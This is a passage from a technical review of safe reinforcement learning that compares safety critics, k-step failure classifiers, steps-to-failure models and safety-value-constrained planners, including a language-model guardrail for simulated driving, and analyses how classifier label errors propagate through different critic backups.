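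In the bridge task, the threshold ε also controlled how much risk the agent took. At ε = 0.05 the agent walked around the pits, and at ε = 0.2 it crossed between them. An unsafety classifier's threshold sets how certain the classifier must be that a state is a failure state, not how much risk of a later failure the engineer will accept.

These failure counts leave out pre-training, which took 50,000 steps for the bridge and 500,000 for the walking robot. The method shifts failures to pre-training, so it needs a setting where they do less harm. The experiments compared the method with SAC without a safety critic and with four earlier approaches to safe or risk-averse learning, but not with a classifier of immediate danger.

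### Recovery RL: one policy for the task and one for safety

SQRL trains a single policy both to earn reward and to keep risk low, and these aims often conflict. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, separates them by using two policies, so the task policy can be trained for reward alone while the recovery policy keeps risk low.

Training begins with recorded violations of the safety constraint. For navigation tasks, the team placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For block-lifting tasks, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements near the block, so that it sometimes toppled something. The recordings do not have to show how to do the task. The algorithm trains the critic and the recovery policy on them before the task policy takes its first step.

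The recovery set contains the state-action pairs whose critic value is above the threshold. When the task policy proposes an action in this set, the recovery policy takes over. The critic keeps learning from what the agent does, so its values describe the combined behaviour of both policies.

The handover creates a problem for the task policy. Suppose it proposes to accelerate and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the algorithm stores the action as "brake", the task policy learns the consequences of braking but not of proposing to accelerate, and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore trained the task policy on the proposed action, "accelerate", paired with the outcome of braking. The task policy then learns that it makes no progress on the task by proposing to accelerate at that point. The critic and the recovery policy still learn from the action the agent took.

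The experiments tested two versions of the recovery policy. One learned directly to choose actions with low critic values. The other used a learned model of the system's movements to plan several steps ahead and chose the plan with the lowest total critic value.

### What Recovery RL's results compare

The six simulated tasks were three navigation problems, a maze that the agent saw only through images, and two tasks in which a gripper had to lift a block without toppling others. In one of these, a second arm moved back and forth through the workspace. In the physical test, a surgical robot called the da Vinci Research Kit, guided by an overhead camera, had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The team ran each method ten times in simulation and three times on the robot.

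The Recovery RL paper scored each method by its total successes divided by its total violations, after adding 1 to both. Compared with the next best method, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. When violations are few, the ratio is very sensitive to each one, so a difference of a few violations can produce a large factor. For example, an agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and about 20 with four.

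Removing parts of the method from the simpler block task showed which ones mattered:

- Without offline pre-training, the method performed much worse.
- Without updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task, performance fell much less.
- Without relabelled actions, the agent rarely completed the task.
- With 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, it still performed well, but below 1,000 it got significantly worse.

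The full set of 20,000 transitions contained only 363 violating states. If the smaller set had the same proportion, about 18 violating states were enough. This is good evidence that bootstrapping can spread a few failure labels over many earlier choices, at least when the recordings show the approach to failure as well as the failure.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The table leaves out two navigation tasks in which Recovery RL almost never violated the constraint.

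| Task | Recorded transitions | Violating states among them | Violations during recovery, direct version | Violations during recovery, planning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Block task | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Block task with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not run |

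In the simpler block task, nearly all violations happened after the critic had triggered a recovery. Either the recovery policy acted badly or the critic triggered it too late for any action to help, and the team's count does not separate these cases. On the surgical robot, the critic triggered no recovery before any of the violations, so it missed all of those hazards. The robot was also the only setting in which a learned classifier supplied the failure labels, by detecting collisions from the robot's readings.

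The experiments compare different uses of a critic. Four of the five competing safety methods, including SQRL, used the same safety critic, pre-trained on the same recordings. The team chose the critic's discount factor and threshold to suit Recovery RL and used the same values for the others, which may have favoured their own method. However, they tuned the competitors' penalty weights carefully.

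The fifth competitor comes closest to using an immediate-danger signal. It had no safety critic and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues included it because it worked surprisingly well for such a simple method, but Recovery RL beat it on every simulated task. The comparison does not isolate the value of a critic, because the penalty method did not receive the recorded violations. The penalty method also used the true labels, so the comparison does not show how a learned classifier would perform.

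### Critics for whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) come closer to directly comparing one-step and long-term prediction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. They began with a one-step safety filter, a set of hand-written rules that computes the probability that the next action is safe. They then trained a critic on the filter's outputs to estimate the safety of an entire option, a behaviour made up of several actions, such as driving to the next intersection.

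For a state *s*, an action *a* and an option *o*, the critic's training target is:

p(s,a) × [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′,o)]

Here p(s,a) is the one-step probability of safety, β(s′) is the probability that the option ends at the next state, and Q(s′,o) is the critic's estimate that the rest of the option will be safe. If the option ends, the probability of safety is p(s,a). If it continues, the probability is p(s,a) times Q(s′,o). A manoeuvre of 20 steps that are each 99% safe is therefore only 82% safe, even though the one-step filter flags none of the steps.

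This design avoids two of SQRL's difficulties. Because an option always ends, the critic needs no discount factor, and the team proved that the backup has a single correct solution. An option's safety also depends only on how the agent carries it out, not on the policy that chooses between options, so filtering the choices does not change the values the critic has to learn. However, the critic only estimates safety up to the end of the option, so it can rate a manoeuvre as safe when it ends safely in a place from which every next manoeuvre is dangerous.

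Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid-based city. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, whatever it chose, so a late attempt to stop near pedestrians could fail. All methods learned to reach the goal on this map. With a critic pre-trained on separate data, the agent violated the safety rules 98% less often than with the one-step filter. A critic that learned during the task reduced violations by 75%, which is the fairer comparison because neither agent had a head start. On a larger map that required a long detour, the agent with the one-step filter never learned to reach the goal.

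The two filters also differed in that one offered the agent single moves and the other offered whole manoeuvres. Manoeuvres alone did not make the agent safe, since agents that chose between the same manoeuvres under a safety penalty or a Lagrangian constraint still had about five times as many violations as the agent with the critic that learned during the task. But the team did not test a critic for single moves, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from looking further ahead. The critic also had better labels than a learned classifier would have given it, because the rules were correct and the sensors were free of noise.

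### Probabilities without a discount

Discounting makes a critic easier to train but changes what its output means. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, explain why designers cannot simply remove discounting. If a robot has a small chance of falling at every step and walks forever, it will almost certainly fall. With a chance of 0.1% per step, the probability of a fall within 5,000 steps is over 99%. An undiscounted critic would correctly give nearly every state a value close to 1, so its output would barely distinguish safer states from more dangerous ones.

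The team found the same result when they trained an undiscounted critic on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using only failure labels. The critic classified every tested state as unsafe, including the 23.6% that were safe. This happens because, outside failure states, the backup's training target is just the critic's prediction for the next state, so a critic that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies the backup equation perfectly.

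Their remedy is to label success as well as failure. The engineer defines a set of target states in which the task is complete, and the critic predicts the probability of reaching one of them without failing first. The training target is fixed in both target and failure states, and there is only one correct solution as long as every run eventually reaches one or the other. This suits tasks with a clear end, such as reaching a goal, better than tasks that go on indefinitely.

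The critic's output is an ordinary probability for a fixed policy, so the team could check it by simulating 4,000 runs from each of 1,000 states and comparing the observed success rates with the critic's classifications. This partly answers the objection that a critic's value can't be verified, although the check requires a simulator and four million runs per system.

The critic then served as a safety filter that switched from a fast policy to a cautious one when the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. The Hopper completed its course in 97.2% of runs with the filter and 90.8% without it. The team attributes the shortfall from the 99% target to a mismatch between the states in the critic's training data and those the fast policy visited.

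A critic can also learn to predict future failure without bootstrapping, by using a Monte Carlo method that learns from the actual outcome after a run ends. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) compares the two approaches for estimating survival from simple failure signals. Bootstrapping did about as well on selected tasks with a simulated four-legged robot but substantially worse on a car task and a humanoid task, so the paper uses Monte Carlo estimates by default. The case for predicting future failure is therefore stronger than the case for bootstrapping, which helps most when complete runs are scarce.

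### Predicting a range of outcomes

The critics described so far predict a single number, whereas a distributional safety critic predicts how likely different amounts of future cost are. This adds little when one failure ends the episode and there is no discount, because the total cost is then either 0 or 1 and the probability of failure determines the whole distribution. It is more useful when harm can accumulate, as with repeated collisions.

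Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. They measure this risk by the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

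Early distributional critics, such as the 2021 method Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, modelled future cost as a bell curve. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that this can fail when a few outcomes are extreme or when outcomes form separate clusters. Many newer critics predict quantiles instead. A critic with 32 quantiles, for example, outputs 32 cost levels that divide the possible outcomes into equally likely groups, and averaging the highest few levels gives an estimate of the worst cases. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also discards the lowest predicted costs to make the estimate more conservative. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies its penalty to the whole predicted distribution.

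Predicting the worst cases better does not guarantee that an agent can avoid them. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost on a navigation task with many hazards. The three with the highest returns had worst-case costs of 110 to 134 against a limit of 25. When the researchers trained agents with a quantile critic and increased the penalty, the return fell towards zero while the worst-case cost stayed above about 130.

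The results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit, where an agent with quantile critics kept its worst-case cost within the cost limit in every training run on three of four tasks. On the two tasks where the researchers replaced the worst-case estimate with the average of all predicted quantiles, the agent was just as safe. They suggest that the results depended on whether the task allowed episodes that were both safe and rewarding, and on how often the policy produced them.

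Quantile critics may be more useful for finding dangerous situations than for controlling actions. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, 2026) trained such a critic for a four-legged robot and used it only to select training conditions, giving the robot more practice where the predicted worst cases were bad. In the 10% of states that the critic rated most dangerous, the rate of collisions within the next two seconds was 6.9 times the overall rate.

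The team then had physical robots cross a raised step, 300 times for each training method. The robot's shank, or lower leg, hit the step in 10.7 of every 100 crossings after training with the critic, compared with 29.0 after training that selected conditions by learning progress. The reduction appeared in all three pairs of training runs. Foot scuffs, however, rose from 14.3 to 29.0 per 100 crossings, about the same as with the standard training method. The cost function included thigh and shank contacts but not foot contacts, so the critic's predictions did not include scuffs.

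## How early a warning must come

A danger signal helps only if the agent can still avoid the failure when the signal arrives. The car heading for the wall needs 20 steps of notice. The driving experiment by Pandya and colleagues is the closest head-to-head test of a one-step signal against a long-range one. It shows how harmful a late warning can be, but several of its figures are easy to misread.

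### A driving test for two kinds of monitor

The simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s along a track 60 m wide and cannot brake. It has to reach the end of the track, 90 m away, without leaving the track or hitting either of two round obstacles, each 20 m across. Every half second, or 5 m of travel, a language model steers the car left, right or straight ahead by outputting a single letter. The model's only input is a short text that gives the car's heading, its distance from the end and edges of the track, and the distance and direction of each obstacle.

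The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 m. It must start turning at least 12 m away if it is heading straight for an edge, and about 8.4 m away if it is heading for the middle of an obstacle. A label on the next state gives a warning at most 5 m away, which is too late to avoid a head-on crash. The warning can come in time only in gentler cases, such as when the car drifts towards an edge at less than about 45 degrees.

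Pandya and colleagues trained the one-step monitor on 200,000 such labels from a language model's driving. The monitor outputs the probability that a proposed action is safe. It cannot suggest a better action when that probability is too low, so an alarm ends the run.

The rival guardrail, ReGuard, is a critic with a worst-case backup. The team built it by fine-tuning a language model with about one billion parameters to output a value for each possible answer. The basic training target for one step is:

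Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) m(s′) + γ min{ m(s′), max Q(s′,a′) }

The margin m(s′) is the distance from the next state to the nearest obstacle or edge, and it is negative in a failure state. Because of the minimum, a crash several decisions ahead lowers the value of the present action. Taking the maximum over *a′* assumes the best driving still possible. The term with 1 − γ makes repeated updates converge to a single answer. For the driving task, the team extended the formula so that a good value also requires reaching the goal.

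A higher value means more safety, unlike the failure probabilities in SQRL and Recovery RL. If the value of the driver's choice is above zero, the car follows that choice. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value, so the same model provides the warning and selects the replacement action.

### What the driving results compare

In one test, each model chose every action the car took. The table shows how often the car reached the goal and how often it crashed or left the track.

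| Driver | What its training signal contained | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with direct access to the simulator's state | Margin after each step | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic policy with privileged labels | Whether the choice matched that critic's policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | Margin after each step | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic policy with a language model as judge | The judge's opinion of the choice | 44.4% | 55.6% |
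| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | No training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The two policies that the team calls myopic learned from a score for one answer at a time, with no account of what happened later in the run. The gap between 77.3% and 44.4% reflects the judge's bad answers rather than the benefit of looking ahead, because the judge was already asked whether the action would keep the car safe in the future and let it reach the goal. Language models not trained for the task also judged poorly. On whether any action could still save the car, GPT-5 and GPT-4o had an F1 score (a measure of classification quality, at most 1) of 0.29, against 0.99 for ReGuard. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a weak guide to how well a current model would judge.

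The policy that scored 81.9% learned to drive safely from labels on single decisions, but those labels already took later consequences into account. The judge's prompt contained the correct answer, and the judge only checked whether the policy's answer matched it. The correct answers came from the critic in the top row, which saw the exact state of the simulator and which the team had trained with the same long-range method as ReGuard. The score therefore doesn't show that one-step labels are enough on their own, since in practice the critic has to be trained first.

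The other test used the guardrails as safety filters for three language-model drivers of increasing size. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three, although the team had trained it with the smallest. The one-step monitor had the lowest failure rate because its alarm stopped the simulation just before a crash. A real car at 10 m/s cannot stop instantly 5 m from an obstacle. The stopped runs counted as neither failures nor successes, and the success rate was no higher than without a monitor.

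Pandya and colleagues used the policy that had scored 81.9% as the one-step monitor's fallback, but success did not improve substantially. The policy had reached that score when it chose every action, including the early ones that kept the car out of trouble. As a fallback, it took control only when the next action would cause a crash, and by then even perfect steering often could not prevent it. ReGuard intervened early enough for its own fallback actions to work, although it overestimated how often they would.

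A classifier with a longer horizon, which the experiment did not include, might have done much better on this track. A car that turns away from an open edge just too late travels almost a quarter of a circle, about 19 m, before it leaves the track. That takes four decisions, so labels for "failure within four decisions" would have covered every doomed state near an open edge.

The team's shopping task has a similar deadline. An agent may remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and must bring the total below $50. Once it has used its removals on cheap items, a warning at checkout is too late. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no extra training, each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models reliably, and the team did not test a one-step monitor here.

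How well a warning to a person works depends on the person's response as well as on timing. In another version of the driving task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver whenever the critic rated the driver's intended action as dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%, even though the researchers had given ReGuard the correct steering direction.

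### Labels for failure within k steps

A classifier can warn earlier if the engineer marks every state that came at most *k* steps before a failure, not only the failure states. Training is still ordinary classification, with no bootstrapping.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues first published this idea in 2016 and developed it in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018) to stop agents from repeating old mistakes. A deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, learns from a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, examples of them disappear from the store. The network then forgets them, and the agent starts causing them again.

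The fear model is a classifier, separate from the DQN, that estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within *k* steps. Whenever a run ends in catastrophe, its last *k* states go into a permanent "danger" collection and the earlier ones into a "safe" collection. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so rare catastrophes continue to affect its predictions. The algorithm multiplies the predicted probability by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the DQN's training target.

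In a toy game, a player climbed a hill for reward and died by going over the edge. A standard DQN kept dying periodically, while all agents with a fear model and a radius of *k* = 5 stopped dying within 14 runs. Agents needed earlier warning in Cart-Pole, where they balance a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. The team found that the unsuccessful agents' fear models gave a warning for exactly the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked far better. The successful fear models often gave intermediate values of 0.1 to 0.5, and the team suspected that this gradual rise made learning easier.

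With *k* = 5, the fear model raised the reward in each of three Atari games but did not always reduce deaths. Deaths fell in Asteroids but stayed about the same in Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues suggested that the agent may have found a strategy that traded lives for points.

Their design removes bootstrapping from the danger signal, but the DQN still bootstraps its reward estimates, which can carry the penalty back to states before the danger zone. In Cart-Pole, this was not enough to make up for a short radius. A safety filter that uses only the classifier cannot carry the penalty back this way, so *k* must cover the whole time the agent needs to react.

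### Choosing k for the car

Suppose the car from the earlier example holds its speed in every recorded run until it hits the wall. The table shows the smallest *k* that leaves room to stop for each speed, and what happens if the engineer chooses *k* = 20 at every speed.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Smallest sufficient k | Distance at which the 20-step label turns on | Result of full braking from there |
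|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 | 20 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 20 | 40 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 30 | 60 m | Hits the wall at about 17 m/s |

No single *k* suits every speed. A value that works at 20 m/s gives too late a warning at 30 m/s and false alarms at 10 m/s. If *k* is cut to 10, the warning at 20 m/s comes 20 m from the wall, and the car hits it at 14 m/s despite full braking.

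At 20 m/s, even *k* = 20 misses some states where a crash is unavoidable. A car that brakes slightly too late takes up to 40 steps to reach the wall, so up to the first half of its braking is labeled safe. Setting *k* = 40 covers these states too, but it also labels a car that holds its speed as in danger from 80 m away, twice its stopping distance. On a street with an obstacle every 80 m, a filter using this label would hardly ever let the car drive at 20 m/s.

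Lipton and colleagues proved a bound that shows how a large *k* can reduce reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time. With a perfect fear model, the agent then loses at most λε of average reward per step. A larger *k* widens the danger zone and so raises ε. With the λ of 0.5 they used for the Atari games, a danger zone that takes up 10% of the time reduces average reward by at most 0.05 per step. With the λ of 40 from the hill game, the bound reaches the largest possible reward when that share is only 2.5%, so it guarantees nothing.

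This kind of label also depends on the driver. Of the 100 runs that pass through the point 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, 70 end in a crash. If those 70 hold their speed, they crash 30 steps later. A 20-step label marks the state at 60 m as safe, while a 40-step label gives it a danger probability of 0.7, even though every driver could still have stopped. The window therefore limits how far back a bad driver's crash counts against earlier states, whereas a label for the whole run sets no such limit.

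Critics have a horizon as well, because a filter misses an inevitable failure *t* steps away if its discounted value, γ^t, is below the threshold. In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, the competing safety critics used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6 and thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4. The team chose these settings from a search that tried discount factors no higher than 0.7. For the simulated one-legged robot, with a discount factor of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, an inevitable failure crosses the threshold only two steps ahead. For the humanoid, with a threshold of 0.4, it crosses only one step ahead. These critics gave little more warning than a one-step classifier. For the car, a warning 20 steps ahead at a threshold of 0.3 would require a discount factor of at least 0.942.

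### Predicting the number of steps to failure

A model can also predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state, which avoids choosing one *k*. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained such a steps-to-cost model in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. At the end of each run, the algorithm labels every state with the number of actions the agent took from there before reaching an unsafe state. If the agent reached none, the label is the longest horizon the model covers. A neural network then learns, again by ordinary classification, to predict the probability that this number falls in each four-step range.

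This output contains more information than a critic's single number. With γ = 0.99, a critic value of 0.5 could mean an even chance of failing now or a certain failure 69 steps away. The agent may have no time to act in the first case and plenty in the second.

The design gives the agent the predicted distribution as an extra input alongside its usual observations, instead of using it as a penalty or a filter. Mani and colleagues argued that heavy penalties early in training make agents so cautious that they stop exploring, and that an explicit measure of danger helps an agent tell risky states from safe ones.

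Adding the model to four standard algorithms for constrained agents raised average performance and reduced average cost or failures for every algorithm on all four test tasks, although results often varied widely between training runs. In a driving simulator, the success rate of one algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), rose from 9% to 47%, while its total cost during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, drops fell from 6,667 to 4,797. In two navigation tasks, CPO's cost per step fell by only about 7%, so most of the gain there was in reward.

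The team tried replacing the steps-to-cost prediction with a single number, the expected likelihood of failure under the current policy. This did not help, and they concluded that CPO's bootstrapped cost critic already contained the same information. Predicting a distribution over steps helped when the model learned only from the current policy's runs, and it helped more when the model also learned from runs of recent earlier policies. Adding these runs covered more of the environment and made the predictions shift less each time the policy changed. The team discarded the oldest runs because data from very different policies would have made the predictions irrelevant to the current one.

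The model's horizon was 80 steps in the navigation tasks and 40 elsewhere. In the driving simulator, lengthening the horizon helped up to about 50 steps. Beyond that, performance worsened slightly, possibly because the longer output gave the agent more numbers to process.

Mani and colleagues acknowledged that the model can miss distant danger. If a long one-way track ends in an unsafe state, the agent cannot avoid failure once it enters, but the model rates the entrance as safe. They considered such cases unusual for robots. Any label with a fixed window has the same weakness, and so does a discounted critic. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to occur in 500 steps has a value of only 0.007.

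### Looking ahead with a model of the system

An agent that has a model of how its surroundings move can work out what will happen after an action instead of learning it from labels. The approach of Thomas and colleagues rests on the assumption that every doomed state leads to failure within some number of steps, H*, which is 40 for the car at 20 m/s. They proved that an optimal agent will always prefer safe actions if it receives a penalty *C* at every step after a failure, as long as

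C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. The later a failure can come, the larger the penalty must be, because discounting weakens it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 0.11 per step if failure follows within 10 steps and 0.49 if it can take 40. With γ = 0.9, the figure for 40 steps is about 67.

Thomas and colleagues also had to choose how far to run their learned model. Ideally, the simulated runs would be longer than H*, but errors grow with length because each prediction becomes the input for the next. They tried 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better. On four simulated running tasks, the agent earned as much reward as the competing safe methods, or more, with a fraction of their violations. However, the agent's reward critic still bootstrapped and could carry the penalty back beyond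 the simulated runs, so these results do not show that ten steps of foresight are enough by themselves.

When engineers know the system's equations, they can do without a learned critic. In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) choose a fixed backup policy, simulate it from the current state and use the worst constraint violation along the way as the safety value for a filter, which changes the proposed action as little as possible. If the car's backup policy is full braking, a two-second simulation from 39 m at 20 m/s ends 9 m from the wall with the car still moving at 10 m/s, so the state passes as safe. A four-second simulation reveals the crash. Knoedler and colleagues proved that the method gives a valid safety value when the simulation lasts beyond the moment of worst violation. They also extended it to bounded disturbances and used it to protect a physical quadcopter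 against errors in its model. A poor backup policy makes the filter overcautious, because it treats states that only a better policy could save as dangerous.

Random disturbances are also a problem for short look-ahead because small risks add up, as in the 20-step manoeuvres described earlier. To keep the chance of failure below 1% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step must stay below about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that a classifier's "safe" verdicts meet this standard would take about 300,000 labelled steps without a failure. Looking far ahead at every step avoids the problem, but Wang, Jing and colleagues point out in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) that the extra computation slows the controller's reactions, which is itself a danger.

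Their controller checks only the next instant, but it chooses actions that keep the probability of staying safe over a long period at or above the required level. As with the privileged labels in the driving test, a one-step check can be enough if somebody has already calculated the long-term consequences. The team did this with simulations and with equations that relate the safety probabilities of neighbouring states.

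### Short plans with a safety value at the end

Model predictive control, a common method in robotics, uses a model to plan the next *h* actions, carries out the first one or few, and then plans again. The planner rejects any plan that breaks a constraint within those *h* steps but does not check what happens after them. Suppose the car plans one second ahead. At 39 m from the wall, a plan to hold its speed would end 19 m short of the wall, so the planner accepts it, although a crash is already certain.

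Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, required each plan to end in a state from which, according to a safety value, the system can stay safe indefinitely. Under this condition, the car may plan to hold its speed for one second from 60 m, because it can still just stop from 40 m. From 58 m, the plan has to include some braking. If the safety value is exact, safety no longer depends on the length of the plan. Once one plan meets the condition, another will exist at the next step, because the controller can complete the old plan and then follow the safe continuation.

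The team tested this on a simulated seven-joint robot arm. The arm had weakened motors and had to carry a heavy load around an obstacle, so a late swerve could fail. The table shows the percentage of 100 trials without a collision. The last column is for a plain planner plus a separate filter that used the same safety value to correct the planner's actions.

| Steps planned | Time covered | Plain planner | Safety value at the end of the plan | Plain planner with filter |
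|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.24 s | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.32 s | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.40 s | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 12 | 0.48 s | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 15 | 0.60 s | 84% | 88% | 82% |

The plain planner became much safer as its plans grew longer. With a safety value at the end of each plan, the safety rate rose by only eight points over the same range, which could be chance with 100 trials per setting. A six-step plan with the safety value was about as safe as a ten-step plan without it. At 15 steps, the three methods were too close to separate, so the safety value mattered most when the plan alone did not look far enough ahead.

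Short plans did not make the method faster, because evaluating the neural network that represents the safety value raised the average planning time for six steps from 10 to 34 milliseconds. The plain planner needed only 23 milliseconds for 15 steps. With the safety value, the arm also stayed slightly further from its target on average. These results are for a safety value that the team calculated from known equations of motion. The network learned to satisfy the reachability equation and to match solutions that an optimizer had found for selected states. Unlike the critics in SQRL and Recovery RL, it did not learn from failure labels.

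On a physical arm with a virtual obstacle, the method avoided collisions in eight of ten trials, compared with three for the plain planner and four for the filter. Each plan covered 0.6 seconds. With plans of that length, the plain planner had avoided collisions in 84% of simulated trials, although the tests differed in speed and other settings. Wang and colleagues found that in 72 of their method's 83 simulated collisions, the arm's state was still safe according to the safety value when the planner first failed to find a plan that met the final condition. So, by that measure, a safe plan still existed in most failures, but the planner did not find it. Requiring a larger safety margin does not reliably help, because it makes a suitable plan even harder to find.

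## What happens to classifier errors inside the critic

The safety value in that robot-arm test came from known equations. Most critics start instead from failure labels, which for harms such as spills usually come from a classifier. If the critic solves the backup equation exactly for the labels it receives, every error in its output comes from the classifier. In practice, the critic's own training and the world model add more errors. How large the classifier's errors become in the critic depends on the backup.

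### Summed costs

The cost critic of a constrained agent adds up the discounted costs of all future steps. Let ĉ(s) be the classifier's output and c(s) the true label. A critic trained on ĉ and an ideal critic trained on c obey the same backup, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the label errors:

Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a) = E[Σ γ^t (ĉ(s_t) − c(s_t))]

For a fixed policy, the critic's error is the discounted sum of the label errors on the states the policy visits, so errors on other states have no effect. If no label is off by more than ε, the sum is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.0. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses the same bound for the effect of a perturbation of size ω on expected reward.

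Suppose the classifier outputs 0.01 on every metre of empty road, which looks like a good result. These errors add up in the critic, which then gives a car that never crashes a value of 1.0. An ideal critic would give that value to a car that is hitting the wall now and will never hit anything again.

A cut-off at 0.5 would turn those outputs into 0 and remove this error, but each remaining mistake would then have a size of 1, and the bound would rise to 100, which is too loose to be useful. How often the policy visits mislabelled states is a better guide. False alarms on 1% of steps add 1.0 to the discounted value on average, or ten false collisions to an undiscounted run of 1,000 steps. Under a limit of 25 collisions, the agent could then have only 15 real ones. Missed hazards lower the total, so a run with ten false alarms and ten missed collisions has the correct total cost.

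### Failure probabilities

The backup in SQRL and Recovery RL multiplies the next prediction by 1 − c(s), so the calculation stops at the first failure. When a classifier supplies c(s), the calculation also stops at the first false alarm. If a car never crashes but the classifier raises a false alarm with probability *p* at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one false alarm in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T without discounting. With p = 0.1% and T = 1,000, an exact critic gives this car a 63% probability of failure.

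With discounting and no end to the run, the value *v* is the same at every step, so the backup becomes v = p + (1 − p)γv. Solving for *v* gives

v = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

which is 0.091 for p = 0.1% and γ = 0.99. The table compares this false-alarm level with the value of a real failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps, the notice that the car needs at 20 m/s.

| Discount factor | Safe car, false alarms on 0.1% of steps | Safe car, false alarms on 1% of steps | Certain failure in 20 steps, no false alarms |
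|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| None, 1,000 steps | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A low discount factor suppresses false alarms, but it suppresses distant failures even more. At γ = 0.7, the default in SQRL, a safe car with rare false alarms scores higher than a car that will certainly crash in 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the car that will crash scores much higher, but false alarms on 1% of steps lift every safe state to 0.50. SQRL's threshold of 0.1 would then block every action. An engineer could raise the threshold, but it would no longer represent the probability of failure that the agent may accept.

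Missed hazards lower the critic's values. If the classifier outputs 0.8 at the wall instead of 1, the value 40 m away falls in proportion, from 0.82 to 0.65. If it outputs 0 and the run ends there, the value is 0 along the whole approach.

### The worst-case backup

ReGuard's basic worst-case backup, written for the value V(s) of a state and without discounting, is

V(s) = min{ m(s), max V(s′) }

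where m(s) is the state's margin and the maximum is over the available actions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses this backup with a learned classifier as the margin function. If V is negative, the system is doomed even under the safest possible policy.

Errors do not build up in this backup. V(s) is the lowest margin along the best path from *s*. If every margin is off by at most ε, the lowest margin on each path is also off by at most ε, and so is the best of those minimums. The discounted version, (1 − γ)m(s) + γ min{m(s), max V(s′)}, is a weighted average of two quantities that are each off by at most ε, so the same limit holds. An error of 0.01 in every margin therefore changes V(s) by at most 0.01, whereas in the summed-cost critic it could grow to 1.0.

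If the margin is the distance to the wall and the measurement is off by at most half a metre, the value computed from it is also off by at most half a metre, however far away the wall is. But a classifier outputs about +1 for safe states and −1 for failure states, so a wrong sign is an error of about 2. This is the full range of the scale, so the bound gives no information about the true value.

The backup also spreads a wrong sign to other states. Suppose the classifier scores a glass wall as open road. A car at 20 m/s can no longer avoid the wall once it is closer than 40 m, but no margin along its path is negative, so the critic scores that whole stretch as safe. At 30 m/s the stretch is 90 m long, even though the classifier is wrong about only a few centimetres of glass. The critic makes the same error for every state that reaches failure only through the region the classifier missed.

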